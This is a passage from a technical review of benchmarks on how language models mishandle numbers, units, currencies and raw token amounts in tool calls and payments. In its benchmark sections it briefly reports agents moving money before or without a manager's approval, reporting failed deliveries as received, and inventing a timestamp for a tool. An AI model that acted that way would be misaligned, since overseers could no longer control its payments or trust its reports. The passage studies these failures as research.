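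The small models nevertheless held the information they needed. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict from the hidden states which of the two quantities was larger. The probes were right more than 93% of the time for every model:

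| Model | Model's own answer | Probe | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81% | 95.62% | 86.69% | 89.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19% | 97.38% | 84.06% | 95.19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81% | 98.44% | 94.44% | 94.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06% | 94.81% | 96.44% | 95.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00% | 96.44% | 95.69% | 99.31% |
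| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44% | 93.50% | 87.75% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 98.88% | 96.19% | 99.00% |
| Average | 57.33% | 96.44% | 91.61% | 94.83% |

A second kind of probe estimated the size of a single number. For Mistral, its typical error was about 2.3% on the artificial test questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Both errors are far smaller than a factor of ten, so the model's hidden states contained a usable estimate of a number's size, at least in the typical case. A probe can't show whether the model uses that estimate when it writes an answer.

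The last two columns of the table come from fine-tuning on 8,000 similar pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards the model only for the correct text, raised average accuracy from 57.33% to 91.61%. The second version also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read off the right answer:

```
total loss = text loss + 0.02 × probe loss
```

Training reduces this loss, and with the extra term the average rose to 94.83%. Most of Mistral's remaining errors disappeared, while Llama 3.1 became slightly worse.

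These results are weaker evidence about scale errors than the headline figures suggest. The mistakes were concentrated in pairs of nearly equal numbers, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, which differ by less than 2%. When the numbers were within about 7% of each other, GPT-4.1 was right 75 to 85% of the time and the small models were close to guessing. A misread exponent is a much coarser mistake, because it makes a number at least ten times too large or too small. GPT-4.1 made some errors at every ratio, and those on widely separated pairs are more worrying because they could come from a misread exponent.

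The test also leaves out cases that matter to an agent. All the exponents were positive, so it contains nothing like the `5e-7` that JavaScript writes for a very small amount, and none of the numbers had units. Every question used the same wording, so the fine-tuned models may have learned the question format along with the notation. The test did not include a large model that reasons before answering.

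### Copying long numbers

Often an agent only has to copy a number, such as a charge identifier or a raw balance, from one place to another. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 attempts for each length and type of string. The models copied random strings almost flawlessly, but when the strings contained long runs of one letter, the models often wrote too many letters or stopped too early.

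When copying text, a model tends to search the original for the last few characters it has written, then write whatever comes next there. In a random string those characters usually occur only once, but in 42000000 the pair 00 occurs five times. Four of those pairs are followed by another zero, and the last is followed by the end of the number. A model that relied on matching alone could not determine which pair it had reached, and so could not determine when to stop.

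Copying too many or too few identical characters can add or drop a zero in an amount, and round transfers in raw amounts contain many zeros. The tests are much harder than copying a payment amount, though. One ether in raw units is a 1 followed by 18 zeros, which is shorter than the shortest string in the test, and the test strings consisted of letters rather than digits. Some of the failures would also have been harmless in a tool call, since 112 of Qwen3.5's failed answers were empty.

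Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found the same weakness with strings built from two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and with lists of 200 to 500 measurements that the models had to turn into a Python list. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of these inputs, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%. The researchers repeated a short block of symbols to a length of 1,000, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

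Wen and colleagues attribute the failures to positional encoding, the part of a model that represents each token's position in the text. They chose symbols that the tokenizers would keep as separate tokens, so uneven splitting can't easily account for the result. A model can therefore lose count of identical characters even when the tokenizer treats them all alike.

A long list is hard to copy perfectly even if each number in it is easy. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the chance of a perfect copy as roughly (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the chance of an error in one text token and T is the number of text tokens. If ε were 1 in 10,000, for illustration, an amount of seven text tokens would contain an error 0.07% of the time, and a list of 3,000 text tokens would contain at least one error 26% of the time. An agent is therefore much more likely to make an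 error when retyping a payroll file than when paying one invoice. The formula treats errors as independent, but the results on repeated characters contradict this.

### Rounding above 2⁵³

Software can alter a long number after the model has written it correctly. Many programs can't store every JSON integer above 2⁵³ exactly, so they round to the nearest value they can store. The number 9007199254740993, which is 2⁵³ + 1, becomes 9007199254740992. A raw amount of 1234567890123456789, a little over 1.23 ether, becomes 1234567890123456768. The result is too low by 21 of ether's smallest units, which are worth far less than a millionth of a cent.

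Rounding therefore keeps about the first 15 digits and changes only the end, whereas a lost zero divides the number by ten. If a log shows that the sent and received amounts differ only in the last few digits, the cause is probably rounding. Rounding almost certainly doesn't explain amounts that differ in length by one digit.

An error that is negligible in an amount can misdirect a payment if it occurs in an account number, because an account number that is off by 21 belongs to somebody else or to nobody. Passing long numbers as text strings prevents this. A string can still be misread if a program creates it from a stored number, because JavaScript writes numbers from 10²¹ upwards in scientific notation. For example, a raw amount of 1,000 ether becomes the text `1e+21`, which the `parseInt` function reads as 1.

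When a log shows only the model's call and the final result, people can attribute a failure to the wrong cause. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) measured ten harnesses, the software that carries a model's tool calls to the programs that run them, and found that every one changed some calls on the way. In one set of production failures, a method that relied on the log attributed 95.1% to the model, although the path between model and program had caused more than half. These figures cover all kinds of changes, not only changes to numbers.

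### Does tokenization cause scale errors?

Changing how numbers are split into tokens would almost certainly not prevent mistakes between cents and dollars. GPT-4's tokenizer encodes 42 and 600 as one token each. In the Shopify example, the model read a T-shirt price of 600 and reported $600, so it had the digits right and the unit wrong. A different split could not have shown that the price was in cents. The same is true of timeouts such as 30 or dates that a program interprets as milliseconds.

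The cause of errors in long raw amounts is less settled. *Number Cookbook* shows that longer digit groups can lead small models to give answers of the wrong length, and Singh and Strouse saw GPT-3.5 add extra zeros to fill up a group. However, most errors in the addition tests changed digits without changing the number's order of magnitude. The copying tests point to a cause other than the tokenizer, since models lose count in long runs of identical characters however they are tokenized. Ni takes the differences between GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini on particular tasks as evidence for the tokenizer's role, but those models also differ in their training data and in many other ways.

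None of these experiments tests whether a model can convert an amount to a token's smallest units, as an agent must when a tool takes raw amounts. To send 42 USDC, for example, the model has to look up the token's decimals and write 42 followed by six zeros. This is neither addition nor copying, and the model can fail by choosing the wrong number of decimals or writing the wrong number of zeros. A test could separate these mistakes by having the model state the decimals before writing the amount, for tokens with 6, 9 and 18 decimals. If the stated decimals were right but the amount had the wrong length, the mistake would be in writing the zeros. Many agents can also use a short program to do the multiplication, which avoids counting zeros, but they still have to choose the right number of decimals.

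## Experiments on units, currencies and local number formats

An agent that converts 42 USDC to a raw amount writes a different number for the same sum of money. Researchers have tested similar conversions with everyday quantities, changing only the unit, currency or number format and counting how many more questions a model gets wrong. Most of these experiments use maths problems or spreadsheets, so no money moves. They also usually state the units, which many tool schemas don't, so the error rates show how well models handle stated units. An agent may also have to work out which unit a tool expects, which is harder.

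### Converting between units

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *NUMCoT*, tested seven early chat models: ChatGPT, three sizes of Llama 2 and three Chinese models. The questions covered 18 units of length, time, weight, money and other quantities, in English and Chinese, at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Easy | 856 grams = ? milligrams |
| Medium | 738 seconds 5 milliseconds = ? milliseconds |
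| Hard | 4 days 387 hours + 81 days = ? days ? hours |

ChatGPT got 48% of the English questions right when it answered directly. A prompt to think step by step raised this to 77%, and four solved examples with their working raised it to 80%. When Xu and colleagues then added the conversion factors the model needed, accuracy fell to 76%. Adding them lowered English accuracy for all seven models, though three of the models improved slightly in Chinese.

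Xu and colleagues attribute most errors to misjudging how the units in a question relate to each other, so these models' main difficulty was probably not that they didn't know the conversion factors. One model, for example, overlooked the factor of ten between decimetres and centimetres. Others got the relation right but made a mistake in the arithmetic. The researchers asked each question only once, so small differences may be due to chance, and current models are far stronger. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a line such as "100 cents = 1 dollar" in a tool's description will prevent errors.

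The medium example resembles the confusion between seconds and milliseconds in timeouts, but it names both units, so it tests whether a model can multiply by 1,000. When a timeout field has no description, the model has to know that it should multiply.

### A correct figure in an unexpected unit

A tool may also return a correct figure in a unit the agent didn't expect. *Fragile Thoughts* tests a similar case, in which a partial solution restates one result in another unit. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the question is how many hours he jogs in total. The altered solution correctly gave the total as 14,400 seconds. A model that divided this by 60, as if it were in minutes, would answer 240 hours instead of 4.

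The table shows accuracy on 100 problems per model, first with the original partial solution and then with the restated result. The last column gives the change in accuracy when the researchers instead planted a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 8.

| Model | Original | Restated unit | Change | Change after a false calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% | −2 | +1 |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% | −1 | −8 |
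| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 96% | −3 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 95% | −3 | −4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 93% | −7 | −3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 92% | −5 | −5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% | −8 | −7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 96% | 90% | −6 | −6 |
| Ministral 8B | 95% | 89% | −6 | −29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 80% | −7 | −35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 77% | −20 | −25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85% | 74% | −11 | −56 |
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% | −33 | −58 |
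| Average | 94.8% | 86.2% | −8.6 | −18.0 |

The five smallest models, at the bottom of the table, lost about 15 points on average after a change of unit and 41 points after a false calculation. The other eight lost about the same after each change, 4.4 and 3.9 points respectively. The larger models were much better than the small ones at catching a false calculation, but their advantage was smaller when a correct figure was given in an unusual unit. This is partly because the small models lost fewer points on units, which left less room for improvement.

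The models' order in the middle of the table means little. Each problem counts for one percentage point, so a drop of two or three points could be chance. The paper marks only the drops of GPT-4o mini and Ministral 3B as statistically significant. Many questions, such as "How long will it take?", also don't specify a unit for the answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

GPT-4o mini's answer of 9,600 seconds is a clearer failure, because that question asked for minutes. The model first worked out the correct answer, 160 minutes, then converted it to seconds, apparently to match the altered line. If an agent did this before a tool call, the log would contain the right amount in the agent's text but the wrong one in the call's argument.

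### Other currencies

*Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,198 maths problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school-level questions, rewritten for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. The rewrites changed names, foods, places and other cultural details but kept every number and every step of the calculation. In the published example, boxes of chocolate bars became boxes of sai bhaji in the Pakistani version. All 14 models did worse on the rewritten problems, with drops ranging from 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

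Karim and colleagues sorted 18,887 errors by cause. Mathematical reasoning accounted for 54.7%, calculation for 34.5%, family relationships for 4.5% and currency for 4.0% (about 750 errors). The currency errors may not all be scale errors, and a misplaced decimal point could have been counted under calculation. Still, unfamiliar money seems to have been a minor source of errors compared with the general effect of unfamiliar surroundings.

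Some of the drop may come from flaws in the rewritten questions. GPT-4o picked out the details to replace, and of the two people who checked 130 questions, one judged its work complete in 73.8% of them and the other in 79.2%. The researchers then corrected the whole set in several rounds. A missed detail can make a problem contradict itself, for instance by leaving one price in the old currency, and failing such a problem doesn't show that a model mishandles the local context.

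For payments, the choice of countries is a bigger limitation. The currencies of all six have an exponent of 2, like the US dollar, so a model that always multiplies by 100 would convert gourdes, lei or rupees to minor units correctly. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model adjusts for a currency's exponent. Tests with yen (exponent 0) and Kuwaiti dinars (exponent 3) would.

### Number words and separators

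Languages also group digits differently. English has a new word for every three digits (thousand, million, billion), and Chinese has one for every four (*wan* for ten thousand, *yi* for a hundred million). In Chinese, 21,600,900 is "two thousand one hundred and sixty *wan*, nine hundred". A reader who mistakes *wan* for a thousand gets 2,160,900, about a tenth of the correct value.

Xu and colleagues tested this with 400 random whole numbers up to a trillion. The table gives accuracy when the models turned number words into digits without examples or written-out steps:

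| Model | English words | Chinese words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100% | 61.25% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.75% | 38% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.5% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.5% | 27% |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 61.25% | 80.5% |
| ERNIE-Bot-turbo | 57% | 74.75% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 50.25% | 75.5% |

When converting words to digits, ChatGPT made no mistakes in English but failed more than a third of the time in Chinese. The three Chinese models scored 18 to 25 points higher in Chinese than in English. When converting digits to words, ChatGPT again did much better in English. Two of the Chinese models did better in Chinese, and the third, ChatGLM-Turbo, did about equally well in both languages.

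Most of the mistakes were in the size of the number. One model read a 6 in the hundred-millions place as billions, and others dropped or misplaced zeros. In the addition tests on GPT-3.5, by contrast, the wrong sums usually had the right length. To convert a number between digits and words, a model must work out how large it is, and it can be wrong by a factor of ten while copying every other digit correctly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had helped with units but hurt here, lowering ChatGPT's score on English number words from 100% to 68%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a longer answer to an easy question gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

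An agent does the same conversion when a customer writes "refund me two *wan* yen" and the tool requires digits. The Indian lakh and crore pose a similar problem, but *NUMCoT* doesn't cover them.

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that analyse spreadsheets and CSV files with Python and command-line tools. Shi and colleagues took questions with known answers and changed the tables without changing the answers. In 84 of the altered tables, they rewrote values in an equivalent form, for instance by storing numbers as text with thousands separators or by turning decimals into percentages. An agent that skipped the conversion would compute a different result or fail. They excluded numbers with an unclear local format, such as a bare "1.234" that could be German or English. Such numbers are the most likely to cause a thousandfold error in an invoice, but neither *TrustDABench*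 nor *NUMCoT* measures how models read them.

Dates and times have local rules too. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests calculations with clock changes and with time zones such as Kathmandu's, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC. Mistakes there shift an appointment by minutes or hours, so they are not scale errors. The results are still relevant to tool schemas, because they show that a model can write more answers in a valid format without getting more of them right. When the researchers gave models explicit instructions on the answer format, the share of valid answers from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, while the share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. On a second set of questions, in more natural language, the same instructions raised Phi-4's accuracy from 28% to 45%.

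### Rescaled columns and financial figures

Shi and colleagues also tested whether agents overlook a column's unit in a spreadsheet, which produces scale errors. They converted a whole column by a fixed factor, such as from kilograms to grams or from yuan to tens of thousands of yuan, and updated the unit label. They kept a question only if an agent that ignored the new label would give a visibly different answer. For example, an agent that adds up shipping weights converted to grams but reports the total in kilograms is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

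Only 15 of the 1,135 altered tables in this part of the benchmark are of this kind. Few source questions qualified, because the column needed an explicit unit with an exact conversion, and the unit could not cancel out in the calculation. With eight models, there were at most 120 attempts. Shi and colleagues group these 15 tables with the 84 tables with rewritten values when they compare levels of difficulty. Together, the two kinds of change broke slightly more of the previously correct answers than rearranging the tables did, for instance by splitting one file into several. Since most of the tables in the group have rewritten values, this result is weak evidence about units.

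Across all twelve kinds of change, 9.1% of Claude Sonnet 5's previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 37% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Added rows that weren't real observations, such as totals, did the most damage for every model.

A second part of the benchmark is relevant to fields whose unit nobody can determine. Shi and colleagues removed information that a question needed, or made two sources contradict each other, and checked whether the agent declined to answer or asked for clarification. They gave full marks for a refusal with the right reason and half marks for noticing the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 24.2 out of 100. The models averaged 16.5 when information was missing and 0.5 when it conflicted. In one case, two columns had the heading "Total Score", and GPT-5.5 picked one and carried on. None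 of these changes simply deleted a unit label, but an agent that rarely stops for two identical headings seems unlikely to stop for an amount column that doesn't indicate dollars or cents.

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, come closer to an agent's ordinary work. Their agents looked up 500 company figures, such as revenue for a given quarter, through tools connected to a database from Daloopa, the company that employs both researchers. Financial reports give some figures in thousands and others in millions, so the task offers plenty of room for thousandfold errors. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, answered 90.8% correctly. Kim and Huang traced its 46 errors to their causes:

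| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong period | 29 |
| Wrong data series, such as gross instead of net production | 9 |
| Other | 7 |
| Wrong sign | 1 |

The error classification has no category for confusing thousands with millions. If the classification is right, any such errors are among the seven in the "other" row, so they affect at most 1.4% of the 500 answers. This limit is rough because Kim and Huang didn't estimate how often the judge model accepted a wrong answer. The judge model also treated "$1.5 billion", "1,500 million" and "1,500,000 thousand" as the same, which is correct for a written reply. But if the next tool had a field for thousands of dollars, an agent that entered 1500 would understate the amount by a factor of 1,000.

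Kim and Huang's test also had two advantages that an agent working with raw filings doesn't have. They left out values that software had tagged without human review, partly because those values had inconsistent units, so the data were cleaner than usual. Their questions generally named the unit for the answer, as in "in USD millions".

### When the local convention is the unusual one

Most of the wrong-period errors in *FinRetrieval* have the same structure as a unit error. The database labels a financial year by the calendar year it starts in, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". The tool's description didn't explain this convention. The agents assumed that the label was the calendar year the financial year ends in and asked for "2023FY". The request was valid, and the tool returned a real figure for the wrong year.

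For companies whose financial year ends in December, the two conventions agree, and accuracy was 95.6% for US companies and 95.8% for others. Accuracy was 64.7% for companies with a March year-end (17 questions) and 78.6% for those with a September year-end (42 questions). These groups are small, but the results support Kim and Huang's conclusion that accuracy was lower on foreign companies, by an average of 5.6 points for Claude Opus, because of conventions and not geography. They suggest stating the convention in the tool's description but did not test this.

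Other results show a similar pattern. ChatGPT handled English number words better than Chinese ones, while models built in China usually did the reverse. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Mistral Saba, a model trained on more text from the Middle East and South Asia, beat some larger models on the Pakistani problems. This is probably because models do best with the conventions they have read most often. If so, errors should be more common in payments in yen than in dollars, and in fields that take raw token amounts than in fields that take whole tokens.

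None of these experiments measured how often each convention appears in the training text, so the explanation remains an inference. The fiscal-year errors can be explained without it, because a person who had never seen the database would probably also have guessed "2023FY".

Habit can't explain the answer of 9,600 seconds in *Fragile Thoughts* either. The question used the familiar unit and GPT-4o mini had worked out the correct figure, but it still switched to the unit in the preceding line. Similarly, a catalogue that returns prices in cents could lead a payment agent to write cents into a refund field that takes dollars, even if the field's description specifies dollars.

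## What tool-call benchmarks show about frequency

A benchmark for agents gives a model tasks and tools, then scores how it uses them. Several recent ones involve payments or financial data, and their designers identified the causes of many failures. None of the benchmarks below counts scale errors separately, so they give only loose upper limits on how often these errors occur. The lowest of these limits are around 1 to 4%, but much lower rates would still matter, since an agent that inflates one payment in 1,000 by a factor of 100 overspends by about 10%.

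### When the model has to convert the amount

The oldest relevant test is Apple's *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,032 scenarios built around 34 tools for jobs such as sending messages, setting reminders and looking up stocks. In its canonicalization category, a model has to turn everyday wording into the form a tool expects, for example by expanding "1B" to 1000000000, replacing "$" with the currency code USD, or working out the date of "this Friday". A model that expanded "1B" to 1000000 would make a thousandfold scale error.

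Lu and colleagues found that this category challenged even the most capable models of the time. But the category also includes requests that need a calendar or a map, such as finding the coordinates of the Golden Gate Bridge. A low score could come from wrong dates and addresses, so it doesn't show how often a model got the size of a number wrong.

Lu and colleagues print an example in which they withheld the tool that gives the current time, which made the task impossible. GPT-4 invented a timestamp and passed it to a tool that calculates the difference between two times. It filled a numeric field without the information it needed, as it would if it guessed between dollars and cents. This isn't a scale error, though, because no conversion factor links the invented time to the real one.

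OpenBlock Labs' *Text-To-Transaction* (2025) is closer to the problem of raw amounts. The company gave models 50 requests such as "send 5 USDC to Alice" and asked for calldata, the bytes that tell a blockchain contract what to do. The calldata for that request contains a code for the transfer function, Alice's address and the raw amount of 5,000,000, written in hexadecimal as 4c4b40 with leading zeros. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 wrote a fully correct transaction only about 30% of the time.

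Most of the failures were in encoding the calldata. An error of this kind could be the wrong number of decimals for USDC, but it could also be a wrong digit in the address or a missing zero in the padding, so the result doesn't show that amounts were the cause. Developers also usually leave this encoding to a software library, so a 70% failure rate for models encoding by hand is a poor guide to how often an agent that uses a library would fail.

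### Payments that went wrong

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models a crypto wallet and 80 payment tasks each. In a typical task, the agent bought prices or company filings from simulated sellers on a budget of a few cents, answered a question and filed an expense report. The payments were real transfers of USDC on Solana. Some sellers cheated, for instance by asking for a second payment for the same file. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and Chen and colleagues gave each failed run one main cause:

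| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | 55 |
| Paid above the listed price | 55 |
| Wrong final answer | 25 |
| Wrong or untraceable data, or a failed delivery reported as received | 12 |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 |
| Incorrect expense report | 10 |
| Did not finish | 8 |

The list has no entry for units. An agent that paid 100 times the price would probably appear under "paid above the listed price", but dishonest sellers could explain every case in that row. Chen and colleagues recorded 60 instances of an agent accepting a quote above the seller's own list price.

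The best models made no payment or budget errors. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 78. A hundredfold overpayment would have been hard to miss. In one published task, the budget was $0.024 and the first 12 purchases cost $0.001 each, so a single payment 100 times too large would have been $0.10, more than the whole budget.

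The agents may not have been able to make this mistake, though. An agent that has to write a price of $0.001 as a raw amount of 1,000 can get the figure wrong. But the purchases went through x402, a protocol for paying per web request, and x402 client libraries can make the payment automatically. The developer's program picks one of the payment options that the seller advertises, and the library builds the transfer. Chen and colleagues don't state whether their agents wrote raw amounts or used such a library. If a library did the conversion, the clean records are no evidence about scale errors in payments.

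The three researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway used to run all 12 models, so they have a stake in agents that buy things. However, their results do little to promote such agents, since the other seven models made payment or budget errors in 5% to 35% of their tasks.

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, traced more of the wrong amounts to their origin. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol each attempted 50 simulated banking tasks eight times, and 658 of the 1,600 attempts earned full marks. The agents got many amounts wrong, and in the cases that Rupawalla explains, the reason was never a unit:

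| Mistake | Agent's amount | Correct or approved amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducted bank fees twice from a customer's credit | $14,597.89 | $14,942.09 | 0.98 |
| Left an unpaid debt out of a division between partners | $16,600 | $16,435 | 1.01 |
| Transferred a larger sum before its approval arrived | $51,800 | $43,650 | 1.19 |
| Ignored money already drawn on a credit line | $19,000 | $7,686.22 | 2.47 |
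| Paid suppliers in full instead of in instalments | $32,800 | $11,480 | 2.86 |

None of the ratios is near 10 or 100, but the last row still looks a little like a unit error. Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $19,200 instead of $6,720 and another $13,600 instead of $4,760. Both payments are too large by the same factor, as they would be if the agent had used the wrong unit. The factor is 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86, because the agent paid each debt in full when the approved instalment was 35% of it. This was an error of judgment, but someone who had only the payment records could easily have mistaken it for a conversion problem.

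Rupawalla also compared payments with their approvals, which comes close to counting inflated payments. In nine of the tasks, agents needed a manager's approval to waive fees and to make loan payments, transfers and draws above $25,000. Of the 316 such actions they carried out, 275 matched an earlier approval, 31 had no earlier approval, five were above the approved amount, and five were $20.47 below it. So at most five of the 285 actions with an approved amount (1.8%) could be payments inflated by a wrong unit, and the $51,800 transfer shows that at least one of those five had another cause.

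This audit would miss most errors that made a transfer too small. A $50,000 transfer sent as $500 falls below the $25,000 threshold and drops out of the comparison. Rupawalla keeps the simulated banks private, so outsiders can't check whether any of the tools took cents. If the instructions, records and tools all used dollars, an agent could copy every figure without converting any.

### Errors filed under units

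*BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes units in its list of error types. Its agents answered 408 investment research questions in Chinese by writing database queries and Python programs, so a wrong unit led to a wrong table, but no money was moved. The study tested nine combinations of model and agent software, and 27% of the 3,672 runs gave the right result.

Auditors then examined 900 runs on 100 of the tasks and sorted the mistakes into 20 types. Units fall under three of them, always together with other things. For 200 of the runs, a second expert labelled the errors without seeing the main audit:

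| Error type | What it covers | Main audit | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread field | A column's encoding or units, wrong or invented columns, keys that link tables | 22 | 16 |
| Miscalculated figure | Formulas, totals, missing values, scaling, currency conversion, early rounding | 83 | 63 |
| Correct figure shown wrongly | Wrong unit, percentage sign or rounding | 0 | 9 |

These counts are loose upper bounds on unit errors. Between 8% and 11% of the runs contained a misread field, but nobody has published how many of those fields were misread because of their unit. The second row's category is so broad that it could include anywhere from zero to dozens of scale errors. In the third row, two reviewers of the same 200 programs disagreed about whether the error occurred at all. Either the second expert was stricter about rounding and percentage signs, or the main audit put those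 cases in another category. Either way, hand counts of rare unit errors look unreliable unless those errors have their own category.

The 25 wrong final answers in *Agent Money Benchmark* could include scale errors too. One published task gives the number of shares in thousands and asks for the combined value of three companies in millions of dollars. If one company has 50 million shares worth $20 each, the data show 50,000 shares and the correct value is $1,000 million. An agent that overlooked "in thousands" would calculate $1 million. Chen and colleagues don't break down the 25 runs, so anywhere from none to all of them could be scale errors.

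Twenty-five runs are 2.6% of the total. Even this isn't a strict upper limit, because a run that paid twice and also misread the thousands would be counted under only one cause. As slight evidence in the models' favour, all 12 models passed a similar task involving the market value of two companies, and the published instructions for the three-company task state both units outright.

### How a wrong unit can pass

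So far the difficulty has been that designers sort failures too coarsely. A benchmark can also score a scale error as a success.

A grader that accepts any answer within 1% of the reference will reject one that is off by a factor of ten, but a fixed margin can let such errors through. If the margin is 0.5, the grader will accept a discount of 0.0015 when the correct value is 0.15. Averaging also makes errors count for less. Lu and colleagues average a run's scores over a list of steps that the agent has to complete, so a run with three perfect steps and one entirely wrong step gets 0.75. Rupawalla's check on the fee task, by contrast, fails an attempt if the customer's balance is off by one cent.

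Some graders convert units before comparing answers. Bo and colleagues' grader does this when an answer names its unit and the reference uses a compatible one, and it never applies a guessed conversion factor. Converting units is fair for a table that a person will read, but, like Kim and Huang's judge model, the grader can pass an answer whose number, without its unit, would be wrong in a tool call.

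The reference answer may also rest on the same assumption as the model's, in which case the benchmark measures agreement with the designer's habit. Suppose the designer writes a refund tool with an `amount` field, gives no unit, and records 42 as the correct argument for a $42 refund. A model that always writes dollars scores 100%, though it would refund 42 cents through Stripe, while a model that writes 4200 because most payment code in its training data uses cents fails.

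Careful review doesn't remove all such flaws. Bo and colleagues' 408 tasks went through four rounds of checks, which found at least one problem in 208 of them. Later tests on 39 tasks still found three reference programs that selected the wrong dates. Reviewers had missed these mistakes because they happened not to change the answers.

Agents can also reach the right result despite a mistake. Of the 380 audited runs that gave the right result, 193 had broken a rule about which dates or versions of the data to use. When Bo and colleagues altered the data to expose such mistakes, 113 of the 193 runs gave a different result from the reference or crashed. Similarly, an agent that misreads cents as dollars but copies the digits into a cents field passes until somebody connects it to a tool that takes dollars.

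Finally, the software around the model may convert the units, as an x402 library can. A benchmark built this way is still useful for measuring how safe the whole system is, but it can't show how often the model would get the unit wrong on its own.

### How many clean calls are enough?

Suppose a benchmark did expose its agents to unit errors and one of them made none. If each call goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance of n correct calls in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

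```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

For 80 tasks, p is about 3.7%. A model with a perfect record on 80 payments could still get one in 27 wrong. The last column of the next table uses the overpayment formula from the section on when unit mistakes make an action larger, and assumes that every error multiplies a payment by 100:

| Calls without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Overpayment at that rate |
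|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 364% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 calls without an error, or about 4,700 calls if one error occurs. Other conventions give slightly different limits. The Wilson interval, which Chen and colleagues use for their pass rates, gives an upper limit of 4.6% for 80 tasks without an error.

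If a model got one payment in 1,000 wrong, an 80-task benchmark would show no such error 92% of the time.

The five models that made no payment errors in *Agent Money Benchmark* can't be pooled to get a reliable upper limit on the error rate, because they were selected for making no errors and all ran the same 80 tasks. Pooling them would give 400 clean tasks and a limit of 0.75%, which is too low.

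Running the same task repeatedly adds less information than running different tasks, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In Bank-World's partnership task, 15 attempts by Gemini and Grok failed, and all 15 paid out the same three wrong amounts. In the credit-line task, 31 of 32 attempts by four different models instructed payments of exactly $19,000. Unit errors are likely to cluster around particular schemas in the same way. If a tester runs 100 schemas 30 times each and finds no errors, and the model either always misreads a given schema or never does, the 3,000 calls amount to only 100 independent cases. The result shows that the model misreads fewer than about 3% of schemas.

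The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Duplicate payments were the main failure in 55 of Chen and colleagues' 960 runs, or 5.7%. But sellers asked for a repeat payment only 108 times, and the agents paid in 52 of those cases, or 48%. For scale errors, the equivalent denominator is the number of calls in which the agent had to convert something. A benchmark in which every figure is already in the tool's unit has no such calls, however many tasks it contains.

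Scoring errors matter more when the error rate being measured is smaller. Lu and colleagues used a language model to play the user, and it invented information or ignored its instructions in about 8% of conversations. Rupawalla had two models judge the parts of each attempt that needed interpretation, and they disagreed on about 3% of the criteria. Neither method is accurate enough to measure an error rate of 0.1%, but a program that compares the amount moved with the amount intended can do so.

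### A test that would measure the rate

A direct test would use groups of tasks that are identical except for their units. In each, the customer has returned one item from a $50,000 order and the company owes $43. The agent finds the price either in dollars or in cents, with the unit stated, and the refund tool takes either dollars or cents. These four combinations separate the habits that an agent might have. The last three columns show what the customer would receive:

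| Price as the agent reads it | Tool takes | Correct argument | Agent copies the digits | Agent always writes cents | Agent always writes dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $43 | dollars | 43 | $43 | $4,300 | $43 |
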